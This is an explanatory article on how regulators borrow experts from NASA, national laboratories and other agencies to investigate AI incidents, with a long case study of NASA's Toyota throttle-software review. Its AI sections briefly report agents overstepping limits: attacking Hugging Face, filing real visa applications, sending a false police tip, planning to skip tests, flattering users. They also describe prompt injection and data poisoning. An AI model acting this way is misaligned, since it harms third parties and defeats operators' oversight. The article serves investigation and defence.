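# Borrowing technical experts from other agencies to investigate AI incidents

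## How agencies borrow investigators, and what an AI investigation needs

When a regulator borrows technical experts, it keeps legal charge of the investigation and brings in specialists for that one case from another public body, such as a space agency, a national laboratory, a standards body or a government AI institute. Regulators have done this when a product failed and its software was a suspected cause. A safety regulator can usually compel a manufacturer to hand over documents and answer questions, but that power is of little use if nobody on its staff can read the code. For this reason, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked NASA to examine Toyota's throttle software in 2010.

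AI incidents raise the same difficulty. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or crosses a limit set by its operator. Many recent cases involve agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as browsing, running code or making payments. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Finding out why an agent did such a thing takes skills that few regulators have in house and evidence that the developer may not have kept. Some people would borrow experts for each case, others would employ permanent investigators, and others would rely on researchers outside government.

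### The legal arrangements

No single US statute deals with the lending of investigators. Agencies rely on general rules about work that one part of government does for another, and the broadest of these is the Economy Act of 1932, which applies where no more specific law does. Under the text in OpenJurist's *31 USC 1535*, the head of an agency may order goods or services from another agency on four conditions:

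- the ordering agency has the money available;
- its head decides that the order is in the government's best interest;
- the other agency can provide the service, or get it by contract;
- the ordering agency's head decides that a commercial enterprise could not provide the service as conveniently or cheaply.

The commercial condition is the most awkward for AI work because private companies and non-profits already evaluate AI models, so a regulator has to explain why government experts would be cheaper or more convenient. It might point to staff who already hold security clearances, or who have no AI developers as clients. The regulator must put its reasoning in a formal written "determination and finding" to support each order. The funding condition also matters in an emergency. The Department of Commerce's *Economy Act Agreements for Purchasing Goods or Services* specifies that the money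 must be "actually available", and a regulator may need to investigate an incident before its next budget.

The regulator requests the experts and pays for them. According to *Economy Act Agreements for Providing Goods or Services*, an older guide from the same department, the lending agency must recover its full cost, direct and indirect, and may not make a profit. The guide also lists what an order has to contain: a description of the services, delivery requirements, a funds citation, a payment provision and the authority for the purchase. The list doesn't cover who directs the experts day to day, or who owns and may publish their report. A regulator that wants the experts to choose their own tests, or the right to release their findings, has to write this into the order.

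The national laboratories have additional rules. The Department of Energy owns them, but contractors run most of them. The department's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), an order approved that August, covers work that department staff or contractors do for other federal bodies without direct funding from the department's budget. The regulator requests the work and, again, pays for all of it. Under the procurement rule in CustomsMobile's *Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects*, a laboratory contractor may accept a project only if its contract authorises such work, the customer reimburses it fully, and the contractor follows the department's policies.

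The department can also refuse. Under the Department of Energy's *Strategic Partnership Projects*, outside work must meet four criteria. It must fit the missions of the department and the laboratory, and it must not harm the laboratory's existing programmes, put the laboratory in direct competition with domestic private firms, or create a detrimental burden later. These criteria predate the department's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), which cancelled the general order of 2018. Federal and non-federal customers now come under separate orders. In practice, the regulator sets the question and the laboratory manages its own people under the department's rules. The project agreement must specify who owns the report.

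NASA makes its agreements under the Space Act, its founding statute, which lets it work with any other US agency on terms it considers appropriate. The regulator makes the request and, under a reimbursable agreement, pays NASA's costs. Under a non-reimbursable agreement, each agency pays its own. NASA's managers direct its engineers, and the agreement specifies who may release the results.

A regulator can also borrow an expert instead of ordering a study. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (5 U.S.C. 3371–3375) allows temporary assignments between federal agencies and state governments, universities and some other organisations, including federally funded research centres such as the national laboratories. The two employers negotiate who pays the salary. Federal agencies usually borrow staff from each other through a detail, a temporary posting for which the host normally reimburses the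 home agency. Under either arrangement, the expert works under the regulator's supervision and the report is the regulator's own. The regulator therefore has more control, and the expert less independence, than if the regulator had ordered a finished study.

All of these arrangements supply people, but none gives them the right to examine a company's systems. That right has to come from the regulator's own powers or the company's consent, and AI investigations depend heavily on it.

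### The steps of an AI investigation

Investigators of AI incidents do the same work as investigators of other software failures. They preserve evidence, reconstruct events, reproduce the behaviour, test possible causes and recommend changes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) follows the investigation of an invented case. A financial advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant has a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), a retrieval store (documents it can search), client histories, and a transaction tool guarded by policy checks. Over several weeks, it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction.

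In ordinary software, an engineer could hope to find the faulty instruction. But a language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no programmer wrote a rule about the fraudulent product. The firm's surrounding code may have no faults. Several different faults could produce the same bad advice. Someone may have poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. A document in the retrieval store may be corrupt. An outsider may have slipped instructions into text that the assistant read, an attack known as prompt injection. The cause may also be a recent update to the model or a weakness in how transactions are authorised.

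Before any of this, investigators need to preserve the evidence, some of which lasts less than a second. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears. The memory of the chips that run the model goes first, followed by the context window (the full text available to the model when it answered), traffic to and from tools, and the state of the host computer. Logs, the retrieval store and the agent's saved records last longer, and the weights and training data last longest. They recommend collecting the shortest-lived evidence within reach first, even if the more durable evidence would prove more.

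Much of the fleeting evidence survives only if somebody was already recording it. In slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, Amazon Web Services (2026) observed that its customers often lack these records: "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." Recorded evidence can also be deleted when its retention period ends. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) found in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A fault can easily go undetected for more than 30 days. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a model Anthropic was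 testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company did not detect this until late September.

To reconstruct events, investigators put the surviving records in order. Ezell and colleagues want a log of every input and output for the model and for each part of the scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools). They also want the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. A browser agent's own log may consist of screen snapshots, which will not show that the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they act. In one OpenAI evaluation, this reasoning included an agent's plan to cheat by skipping tests. But such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so investigators cannot assume it explains why the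 agent acted.

Investigators need the company's records as well as the AI system's. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists design changes made after release, documented safeguards, registers of assumptions about risk, and the paths staff use to approve or escalate decisions. In the adviser case, these records might show who approved the fine-tuning data and whether anyone had checked it. This part of an investigation requires interviews and document work, which a regulator's own staff may do better than a visiting engineer.

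An AI model's behaviour is harder to reproduce than that of most software. Its output is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. The result also depends on the model's version, its settings, the contents of the retrieval store and the state of the tools. A single run in which the assistant gives sound advice proves very little, so investigators have to repeat the test many times and report how often the behaviour occurs.

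Investigators may also be testing the wrong model, because providers update and retire models, sometimes without notice. Someone examining a seized computer can go back to a preserved copy of the disk, but an outside investigator usually has no copy of the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact version, configuration and retrieval state that produced it. They list this as a capability the field still lacks.

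Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for testing causes that covers three kinds of factor. System factors come from how the developer built the agent: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the circumstances of the incident, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handled its inputs, which the framework sorts into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Ezell and colleagues use this last category to generate hypotheses, without assuming that agents think as people do.

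System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which is the most direct cause of the harm. In the adviser case, the cognitive error was that the assistant treated a fraudulent product as a suitable recommendation. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, which is a system factor, or a corrupt document in the retrieval store, which is a contextual one. An investigator who stopped at the cognitive error would have described the failure without finding its root cause, the underlying condition without which it would not have happened. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that there may have been no attack, and the model may have given harmful advice while working as built.

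Sometimes even the developer cannot name the cause with confidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company suspected several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, and could say only that the combination "may have played a part". OpenAI had every record and full access to the model, so borrowed experts should expect some of their own findings to be just as tentative.

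An investigation's recommendations depend on the kind of cause it finds. If a malicious web page hijacked an agent, the developer can screen inputs better, and the deploying firm can block untrusted sites. A fault in the model's weights cannot be fixed by correcting a line of code. The developer can retrain the model, filter its outputs or withdraw it, and then has to repeat the tests to see whether the behaviour has gone.

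### Three levels of access

How many of these steps investigators can complete depends on what they are allowed to examine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide investigator access into white-box, grey-box and black-box, and their adviser case includes one party with each level of access.

The model's provider has white-box access to the weights, the training and fine-tuning data, and the records of how it built the model. It can estimate which training examples contributed most to the bad advice, compare the weights with those of a known good version, and search for planted triggers. In the example, the provider traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning data, a finding that Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade as high confidence. They still treat such results as indicators rather than automatic proof. In large models, the methods are often approximate and the results are hard for others to reproduce.

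The advice firm has grey-box access. It holds the logs, prompts, retrieval store and record of tool use, but it cannot inspect the model. The firm replays the conversations against the parts it controls and finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. It also finds that the policy checks ran as configured. Both results suggest, with medium confidence, that the cause lies in the model, and the firm cannot investigate further without the provider.

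The regulator starts with black-box access, which means inputs, outputs and whatever else the companies choose to supply. It can question the assistant repeatedly or build a surrogate model that imitates it. These methods can show that the harmful advice is systematic, but not whether the cause lies in the model or in what the model was reading. The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model, and it reaches only a low-confidence conclusion about the cause.

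The weights and training data survive longest and often explain the most, but outsiders are least likely to get access to them. An expert borrowed from a national laboratory starts with the same access as the regulator. The expert can run better black-box tests, but still can't tell a poisoned model from a poisoned document if both look the same from outside. A regulator planning to borrow experts would do well to secure access first, or at least to demand preservation of the model the day it hears of the incident.

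In practice, access rarely fits the three levels neatly. An investigator may get the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers prepare secure programmes in advance, so that investigators can examine a model on the company's premises or through special interfaces that expose more of it than customers see. They cite as a precedent the joint testing of OpenAI's o1 model by the British and American government AI institutes, though this took place before release, not after an incident. The three-level scheme is new, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow across a body of real investigations.

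### What US agencies ask developers to keep

American developers have had official guidance on some of this since October 2026, when NIST's AI testing centre (CAISSI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The document uses "super intelligence", the US administration's official term for all AI since September 2026.

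The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only measures, explicit or implicit, that set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. In Hoefer's example of a control incident, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August 2026.

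An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker's prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor drove the agent, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. The label therefore depends on what the investigation finds. When the financial assistant makes its unauthorised transaction, nobody can yet tell whether it acted uninstructed or because someone had poisoned its data, and a regulator with black-box access might never find out.

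Other rules set different thresholds. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, which excludes near-misses. California's SB 53 does cover one kind of event short of harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception. An event could therefore bring in investigators under one law without having to be reported under another.

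The fifth of the ten practices is to "collect, retain, and analyze" evidence. According to Hoefer's summary of the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes, write after-action reports, and strengthen controls before the system resumes work. Other practices include notifying the government and the affected parties, and sharing information publicly. The agencies also recommend partnerships with independent external auditors and evaluators. A developer that did all this would have most of the grey-box evidence that borrowed experts need. But developers can ignore the guidance without breaking any rule, and the incidents most in need of outside investigation may well come from companies with poor records.

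More detailed guidance is on the way. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. In *AI Incident Management*, presented at the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separated attacks on AI systems from harm through misuse or malfunction, and proposed work on each. They also quoted the AI Action Plan, in which the government tells NIST to help bring AI into the standards and technical capabilities of incident response teams, including their "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders take to a site. NIST's announcement of the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists areas for future work that include evidence collection and how to divide responsibilities among those who develop, deploy and use AI models.

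## NASA's investigation of Toyota's throttle software

NASA's study of Toyota's electronic throttle is the best-documented case of a regulator borrowing experts to look for a software fault. NASA published its methods and most of its results, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed them. Engineers working for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit later examined the same software and reached a different conclusion.

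### Why NHTSA turned to NASA

The study concerned unintended acceleration. In August 2009, four people died near San Diego in a Lexus, one of Toyota's brands, after a floor mat made for another model trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled nearly eight million US vehicles in 2009 and 2010 because of trapped or sticking pedals. The recalls did not end suspicions about the electronics, which some owners had held since at least 2005. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement of the results on 8 February 2011, members of Congress had asked NHTSA in February 2010 to study whether electronics or software could cause unintended acceleration.

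The hearings also raised doubts about whether NHTSA could do this work. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, a chapter of their 2012 report on car electronics (Special Report 308), describes electronic tests the agency had already run on a Lexus, in which engineers fed electrical signals into the wiring and held a strong magnet near the throttle and pedal sensors. The engine idled faster, at up to about 1,000 revolutions per minute, but the throttle never opened wide. NASA offered much broader expertise in software analysis, electronics engineering, systems safety and electromagnetic compatibility, the study of how electrical interference affects equipment.

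NHTSA had borrowed investigators before. In the 1980s it twice enlisted the Transportation Systems Center, part of its own department, after a surge of complaints about the Audi 5000. The centre concluded that most of the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The Toyota case differed in that the agency went outside its department and the suspected cause was a large body of code.

Daniel Smith, the department's senior official for vehicle safety, asked NASA whether weaknesses in the throttle system's design or implementation could cause unintended acceleration. The study also had to establish whether this could realistically happen to ordinary drivers. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), which makes independent technical assessments, carried out the study.

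NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) lists 33 technical staff and three administrators from nine NASA centres and several contractors. The director of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center approved the study on 4 March 2010, and the final report is dated 18 January 2011, just over ten months later. Under a Space Act agreement of April 2010, NHTSA reimbursed NASA in full. A second agreement, in August, provided for only partial reimbursement, so NASA bore some of the cost. The total cost is unclear, and Kane, Liberman and colleagues (2011) wrote in *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, a critique from the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, that they did not know it.

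### How an electronic throttle works

A petrol engine's power depends mainly on how much air enters it, which the throttle valve controls. In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to this valve. Toyota replaced the cable with electronics in the 2002 Camry. Two sensors measure the pedal's position and send voltages to a computer, the engine control module, which calculates how far the valve should open and drives a small motor to move it. The module has a main processor that runs the throttle software and a second processor that monitors the main one.

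The system has several defences against faults. If the pedal sensors send implausible signals, the computer stores a diagnostic trouble code, which a mechanic can read later, and switches to a restricted "limp home" mode, in which the throttle can open only about 15 degrees beyond idle. Separately, the computer cuts the fuel above 2,500 revolutions per minute if either sensor indicates that the driver has released the pedal. The brakes do not depend on the throttle system.

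The most serious complaints described a car that surged for seconds or minutes, resisted the brakes and then behaved normally. NASA calculated that the throttle would have to open more than 25 degrees beyond idle to cause such a surge. An electronic cause would therefore have to open the throttle that far, bypass every safeguard, leave no diagnostic code and then disappear.

### Complaints, repairs and fault diagrams

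The team began with NHTSA's database of complaints from owners. Of the 426,911 complaints about all makes from 2000 to 2010, the reviewers classified 9,698 as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of these concerned Toyotas. Six reviewers, four from NESC and two from NHTSA, then read 831 complaints about Camrys with electronic throttles, with at least three reviewers reading each complaint. They sorted the complaints by how far the throttle must have opened if electronics were responsible. More than half fell into the most serious group, which covered large throttle openings with no known cause.

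NASA found no consistent rise in complaints when Toyota introduced electronic throttles across its models. Complaints did rise after news coverage, including those about other manufacturers. The team used the complaint database as a source of clues rather than a measure of how often the problem occurred, because nobody knew how many drivers had experienced an event and never reported it.

NASA's investigation concentrated on the 2005 Camry with a four-cylinder engine, which had a consistently high rate of complaints relative to sales and shared components with earlier and later versions. The team could not find a car that would surge repeatedly on its own, so the engineers could not observe the fault and trace it back to its cause. They had to work out how the system might fail and then look for signs that it had.

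The NASA team drew fishbone diagrams, which arrange possible causes as branches leading to a failure, and fault trees, which show the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it. The team took its test scenarios from these diagrams. It also assessed theories that NHTSA passed on from outside engineers and members of the public, which ranged from short circuits in the pedal to cosmic rays.

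The team used warranty records to check one important scenario, in which two faults in the pedal sensors could imitate a driver pressing the pedal. A single fault would normally set a trouble code and send the owner to a dealer. The team reasoned that if double faults were happening, single faults should be far more common. But Toyota recorded only 249 Camry repairs with pedal codes in the first 36,000 miles of driving, compared with 305 complaints of strong acceleration over the same distance.

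### Reading the code

NASA's engineers had what AI investigators would call white-box access to the software. They could examine the source code, circuit drawings and design documents, and could question the people who had written them. According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the software appendix to the main report, the team read the code from mid-April to mid-August 2010 in offices that Toyota controlled. These were near the company's US headquarters in Torrance, California, and, from June, also at a law firm in San Jose. NASA agreed not to take the code away. Toyota provided the computers, so NASA encrypted its own tools and interim results.

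The team met Toyota's engineers several times a day. It submitted more than 100 formal requests for information, and engineers in Japan worked on many of them overnight. Toyota also flew in specialists for a week or two at a time. The comments in the code were in Japanese, so the team relied on interpreters and translation software. All this help made it possible to do the work in four months, but it also meant the investigators learned the system largely from the company they were investigating.

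The software had about 257,000 lines of source code, not counting comments, plus about 40,000 lines in header files, which define how its parts connect. NASA examined it in several ways.

Static analysis searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. The team used the commercial tools Coverity and CodeSonar, a research tool called Uno, and the strict settings of a standard compiler, because each tends to catch different errors. Coverity issued 418 warnings, or 1.41 per thousand lines of code. NASA considered a rate near or below one a sign of a well-managed development process. The engineers reviewed the warnings and found none that led to unintended acceleration.

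**Model checking** explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of the software, including combinations too rare to appear in ordinary tests. The team used Spin, a tool that one of its members had created, and modelled the parts of the software that read the sensors, interpret the pedal and control the throttle motor. Spin found some potential problems, but they all required unrealistic delays, and NASA could not connect any of them to unintended acceleration.

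The team simulated the pedal, throttle, cruise control, idle speed and diagnostic functions in the engineering program MATLAB. They compared the results with tests on laboratory simulators and real Camrys, and refined the models until their results matched the tests.

NASA's team used timing analysis to calculate the longest time a software task could take to run, since a task that overruns can delay others. The tool needed manual help with each task, so the team analysed only a sample. Every task for which it got a result needed less than a tenth of its available time.

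The structure of the code made some of this work harder. Programs often limit access to each variable (a stored value, such as the pedal position) to the part of the software that needs it. In the Camry's software, every task could access 82 per cent of the data objects, so one task could in principle overwrite a value that another depended on. NASA counted 11,528 shared variables whose values could change. Checking how tasks used all of them would have required inspecting the whole system, much of it by hand.

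The software also contained recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Each call uses more of the stack, a limited area of memory for temporary data, and if the stack overflows it can corrupt whatever is stored next to it. Toyota had allowed 4,096 bytes for the stack. Its tool predicted a maximum use of 1,688 bytes, but could not account for recursion. NASA traced the recursion at one of three places in the code and did not analyse the other two.

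The team ran out of time on other tests as well. It assembled a version of the complete program that could run on ordinary computers, but it started only in mid-July and got only intermediate results. It also wanted to test how the car behaved when its processor restarted repeatedly. The appendix lists these tasks as future work. The statistical part of the timing analysis was only "as detailed as time permitted", according to the appendix.

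### Testing the hardware

Other engineers tested the physical system on laboratory benches and on six Camrys from model years 2002 to 2007 whose owners had complained of unintended acceleration. They took components apart and introduced faults, such as broken connections and short circuits, to see how the safeguards responded.

NASA examined a faulty pedal that NHTSA had recovered from an owner and found a tin whisker inside. Tin whiskers are hair-like crystals that can grow from tin surfaces and conduct electricity. This one had caused a 248-ohm short circuit between the two pedal signals. A second whisker of similar length had not touched anything. The team also found whiskers in similar places in pedals of the same type that had not failed.

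The team reproduced this short circuit in a 2005 Camry. If the fault appeared while the car was being driven, the computer detected it and limited the throttle. If it appeared while the car was off, and the driver then started the car with the pedal partly pressed, the computer stored no fault code. Pressing the pedal slowly then produced a jumpy response, and the throttle could open fully. Pressing it quickly triggered limp home mode. In every case, the throttle closed when the driver released the pedal, and the brakes worked.

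The team also exposed the six cars to radio waves of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in typical certification tests. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened. In a separate test, engineers separated both pedal wires from the rest of the cable and found they could raise the engine speed by injecting an electrical signal directly into them. NASA judged that this would not happen in normal use.

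### What NASA found, and what the government announced

NASA identified two theoretical ways for the electronics to open the throttle wide without leaving a trouble code. The first was the double fault in the pedal sensors. Both faults would need electrical resistances within a narrow range and would have to occur in the right circuit at the right time. The warranty records showed no sign of this. The second was a malfunction in the main processor that opened the throttle, kept the rest of the engine running properly and escaped detection by the monitor. The team found no path in the software that would produce such a malfunction.

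NASA did find single faults that could cause smaller problems. Some could open the throttle by less than 5 degrees, which might explain complaints of surging or a high idle speed. Another could make the throttle jump to 15 degrees when the driver pressed the pedal. The driver could end all of these by releasing the accelerator, or overcome them by braking. No electrical failure in the throttle system disabled the brakes, although a driver who pumped them while the throttle was wide open could lose some or all power assistance.

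In its report, NASA did not consider the electronics "a likely cause of large throttle openings", but it added that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". The software finding was limited to the 2005 four-cylinder Camry, to "the tools utilized during the course of this study", and to defects that could cause unintended acceleration on their own. The report's only recommendation was that NHTSA consider whether the findings called for more research, regulation or policy, including the kinds of safety controls that railways, aerospace and medicine already used.

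Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, ruled out an electronic cause when he presented the results. "The verdict is in," he said. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Michael Kirsch, who led the NASA team, made a much weaker claim in the same announcement, saying that the team had found "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations".

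The U.S. Department of Transportation, in its own text, also claimed more than NASA had reported. It said the engineers had found no electronic flaws "capable of producing" the large throttle openings behind dangerous high-speed incidents. But NASA had described a pair of pedal faults that could in theory produce such openings, and had found one of the necessary conditions in a real pedal. NASA judged the combination unlikely but did not rule it out.

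### The critics and the National Academies

In their May 2011 critique, Kane and colleagues objected to how the agencies had organised the study. The NHTSA officials who directed it had overseen the earlier Toyota investigations, which had cleared the electronics. NASA's team had no specialist in automotive engine management and, in the critics' view, depended on Toyota's engineers to explain the system. Exponent, a firm Toyota's lawyers had hired to help defend a class action, had analysed the warranty claims. Kane and colleagues argued that the agencies used this analysis to dismiss the tin whiskers. They also complained that redactions in the published reports prevented a proper review.

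These objections do not prove that NASA was wrong, but the one about Exponent affects a central step in the agency's reasoning. NASA argued against the double pedal fault largely because there were few repairs, and the repair records came from Toyota. NASA's own results also showed that a short circuit could sometimes exist without setting a code, and a fault that sets no code is less likely to appear in warranty data.

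Some of the other criticisms are weaker. Kane and colleagues wrote that NASA never carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method that lists how each component can fail and what would follow. But the National Academies reproduced a shortened version of one from NASA's report. The critique also cited an independent analysis which found that, even before the publicity, Camrys with electronic throttles attracted complaints at a much higher rate than older ones. The raw totals are 110 complaints about the 1998–2001 models and 544 about the 2002–2006 models, but they include complaints that followed the publicity, and the database search began in 2000, when the oldest of these cars had already been on the road for some time.

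The National Academies' committee found that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation of the electronic throttle as a cause of high-power acceleration. The committee based this finding only partly on NASA's work. It also relied on NHTSA's earlier investigations, NHTSA's analysis of thousands of complaints, and data from crashed cars.

The new crash data came from NHTSA's investigation of 58 crashes of Camrys with electronic throttles. After NHTSA excluded those with no usable data or no sign of unintended acceleration, 40 remained. In one, a floor mat had trapped the pedal. Investigators attributed the other 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. In 29 of those, the car's event data recorder showed no braking, and in six more the driver braked only in the last second or at the moment of impact. However, NASA noted that the recorder in the 2005 Camry, the model whose software it had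 studied, did not store data from before a crash. The crash records could therefore provide little evidence about that model.

The committee considered only whether the investigations had given NHTSA a sound basis for its decisions, not whether they had explored every way the electronics could fail. It also thought the difficulties NASA described with the code suggested that the software's structure made it hard to establish with high confidence that the system was dependable.

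### The testimony in Bookout v. Toyota

Other engineers soon had the chance to investigate further, in a lawsuit over a crash involving a 2005 Camry that killed Barbara Schwarz. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Morning Trial Proceedings* (2013) lists her estate and Jean Bookout among those suing Toyota. Yoshida's *Toyota Case* (2013) reported that, of several hundred such cases, this was the first in which a jury heard extensive testimony from experts in embedded systems, the computers built into machines.

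Michael Barr, an embedded-systems engineer, was the main software witness. His team had the code for about 18 months, while NASA had it for four, and could build on NASA's published work. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr listed work that NASA had not had time to do. His team studied the internals of the operating system, which decides when each task runs, and read the monitor processor's code. It independently calculated how much stack memory the software might need and ran parts of the main program in a simulator. It also tested Camrys to see whether the defects it had found could cause a loss of throttle control.

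Barr concluded that they could. His theory centred on a task whose real name was confidential and which the court called Task X. According to *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit*, a summary of his testimony on a system-safety mailing list, the task set the throttle angle, ran the cruise control, handled several of the main processor's fail-safes and stored trouble codes. If corrupted memory stopped this one task, the car could lose control of the throttle and some of its fail-safes at once, and no trouble code would record the failure. NASA had described this kind of hidden malfunction in theory but had not found one.

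The two teams also had different information about the hardware. NASA had listed error detection and correction, which catches and repairs damaged bits of memory, among the main processor's protections. Barr testified that the 2005 Camry did not have it. He also said the stack could overflow, whereas Toyota's calculation had suggested ample room. If he was right about the missing protection, NASA had assessed the risk of corrupted memory assuming a safeguard that the car lacked.

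On other points, the experts agreed about the facts but drew different conclusions. Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, told the jury that the system had more than 10,000 global variables, which are values that any part of the program can access. NASA had published a similar count and treated it mainly as an obstacle to analysis. Koopman considered the number enough by itself to conclude, "It is not safe." Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reported that he and Barr also criticised the lack of peer review of the code and Toyota's failure to check the software on the second processor.

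Barr testified that the death of Task X was more likely than not the cause of the crash. He could not show directly that the task had stopped in Bookout's car, because the car kept no record of what its software was doing. The plaintiffs relied partly on evidence from the road. In slides about the case, Koopman (2014) noted that the car left 150 feet of skid marks, which implied that the driver was braking while the throttle was open.

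The jury found against Toyota on 24 October 2013, and the parties then settled. *Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) described the engine software as central to the trial. A civil jury has only to find the plaintiffs' account more probable than Toyota's, which is a lower standard than an engineer would use to confirm a root cause.

An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) also raised a technical objection to Barr's theory, pointing out that the monitor processor had its own check on the brakes. If Task X died and the driver then pressed or released the brake pedal, the monitor should have detected the inconsistency after about 200 milliseconds and returned the throttle to idle. About three seconds later, it would have stalled the engine. This would make a long skid with an open throttle hard to explain. But as the article describes it, the check depends on a change in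 the brake pedal, so it might not help a driver who was already braking steadily when the task died. The author had not seen the source code and worked from the trial materials.

The disagreement therefore remains open, though the testimony exposed limits in NASA's study. Barr's team had more time than NASA and independently checked matters on which NASA had accepted Toyota's account, though its access to the main program was no better. The team was also working for one side in a lawsuit, so it had a strong incentive to find a fault, and Toyota had a strong incentive to deny one.

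### What "no evidence of a fault" can show

Failing to find a fault means little if the search was unlikely to find one. Toyota reported about 35 million miles of system-level testing from 2005 to 2010, and NASA estimated that owners reported unintended acceleration about once in every 1.4 billion miles. Even if electronics had caused every one of those events, Toyota could have expected only 0.025 events in its tests, so it had a 97.5 per cent chance of seeing none. It would have needed about 4.2 billion miles for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If owners reported only a tenth of the events, it would have needed 420 million miles, still 12 times what it drove.

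Code analysis can find faults that are too rare to show up in road tests, because engineers don't have to wait for the faults to happen. But its results hold only for the code the engineers examined, and only if their assumptions about the hardware are correct. NASA's model checking covered selected parts of the program and its timing analysis covered a sample of tasks, so neither could rule out a fault in the rest of the software.

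The strength of the evidence against a fault also depends on whether the fault would have left a trace. Most single faults in the pedal sensors should have set codes and led to repairs, so the low number of repairs is evidence against the double fault, although its strength depends on Toyota's records and on how often a short circuit escaped detection. A software malfunction might have left no trace. The Camry's main processor could restart in about a tenth of a second without recording the restart, and NASA found no way to recover the state of the software after an incident. The lack of such records is therefore very weak evidence that the software didn't fail. NASA's report reached the same "not found" for both scenarios, but the evidence against the pedal faults was considerably stronger.

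NHTSA could reasonably close the case even though NASA's result was inconclusive. To order a recall, NHTSA has to show that a substantial number of failures have happened or are likely, and that they create an unreasonable risk. NASA's findings did not meet that standard. However, they did not justify LaHood's claim that no electronic cause existed.

Investigators of AI incidents will face the same problem whenever they fail to reproduce a behaviour. Suppose borrowed experts run an AI agent 10,000 times, independently and under the same conditions, and it never repeats the action that caused the harm. They can say with 95 per cent confidence that the action occurs in fewer than about three runs in 10,000 under those conditions. If customers run the agent a million times a day, that would still allow up to 300 incidents daily.

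## The case for borrowing experts when an incident occurs

Advocates of borrowing argue that serious failures are infrequent and each calls for a different mix of skills, so a regulator that hired for the last failure may have the wrong people for the next one. Good specialists are also hard to find, and a regulator, unlike a space agency or laboratory, cannot keep them busy between incidents. Advocates conclude that the regulator should employ enough engineers to recognise a problem and ask the right question, and borrow the rest of the team from other public bodies when it has a case that needs them.

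### Why a regulator cannot employ every specialist

NHTSA's defects office investigated unintended acceleration 24 times between 2002 and 2010, according to the National Academies. Each time it blamed a mechanical fault or a driver pressing the wrong pedal, causes that its own investigators knew how to find. It did not look for outside specialists in software and electrical interference until the Toyota controversy.

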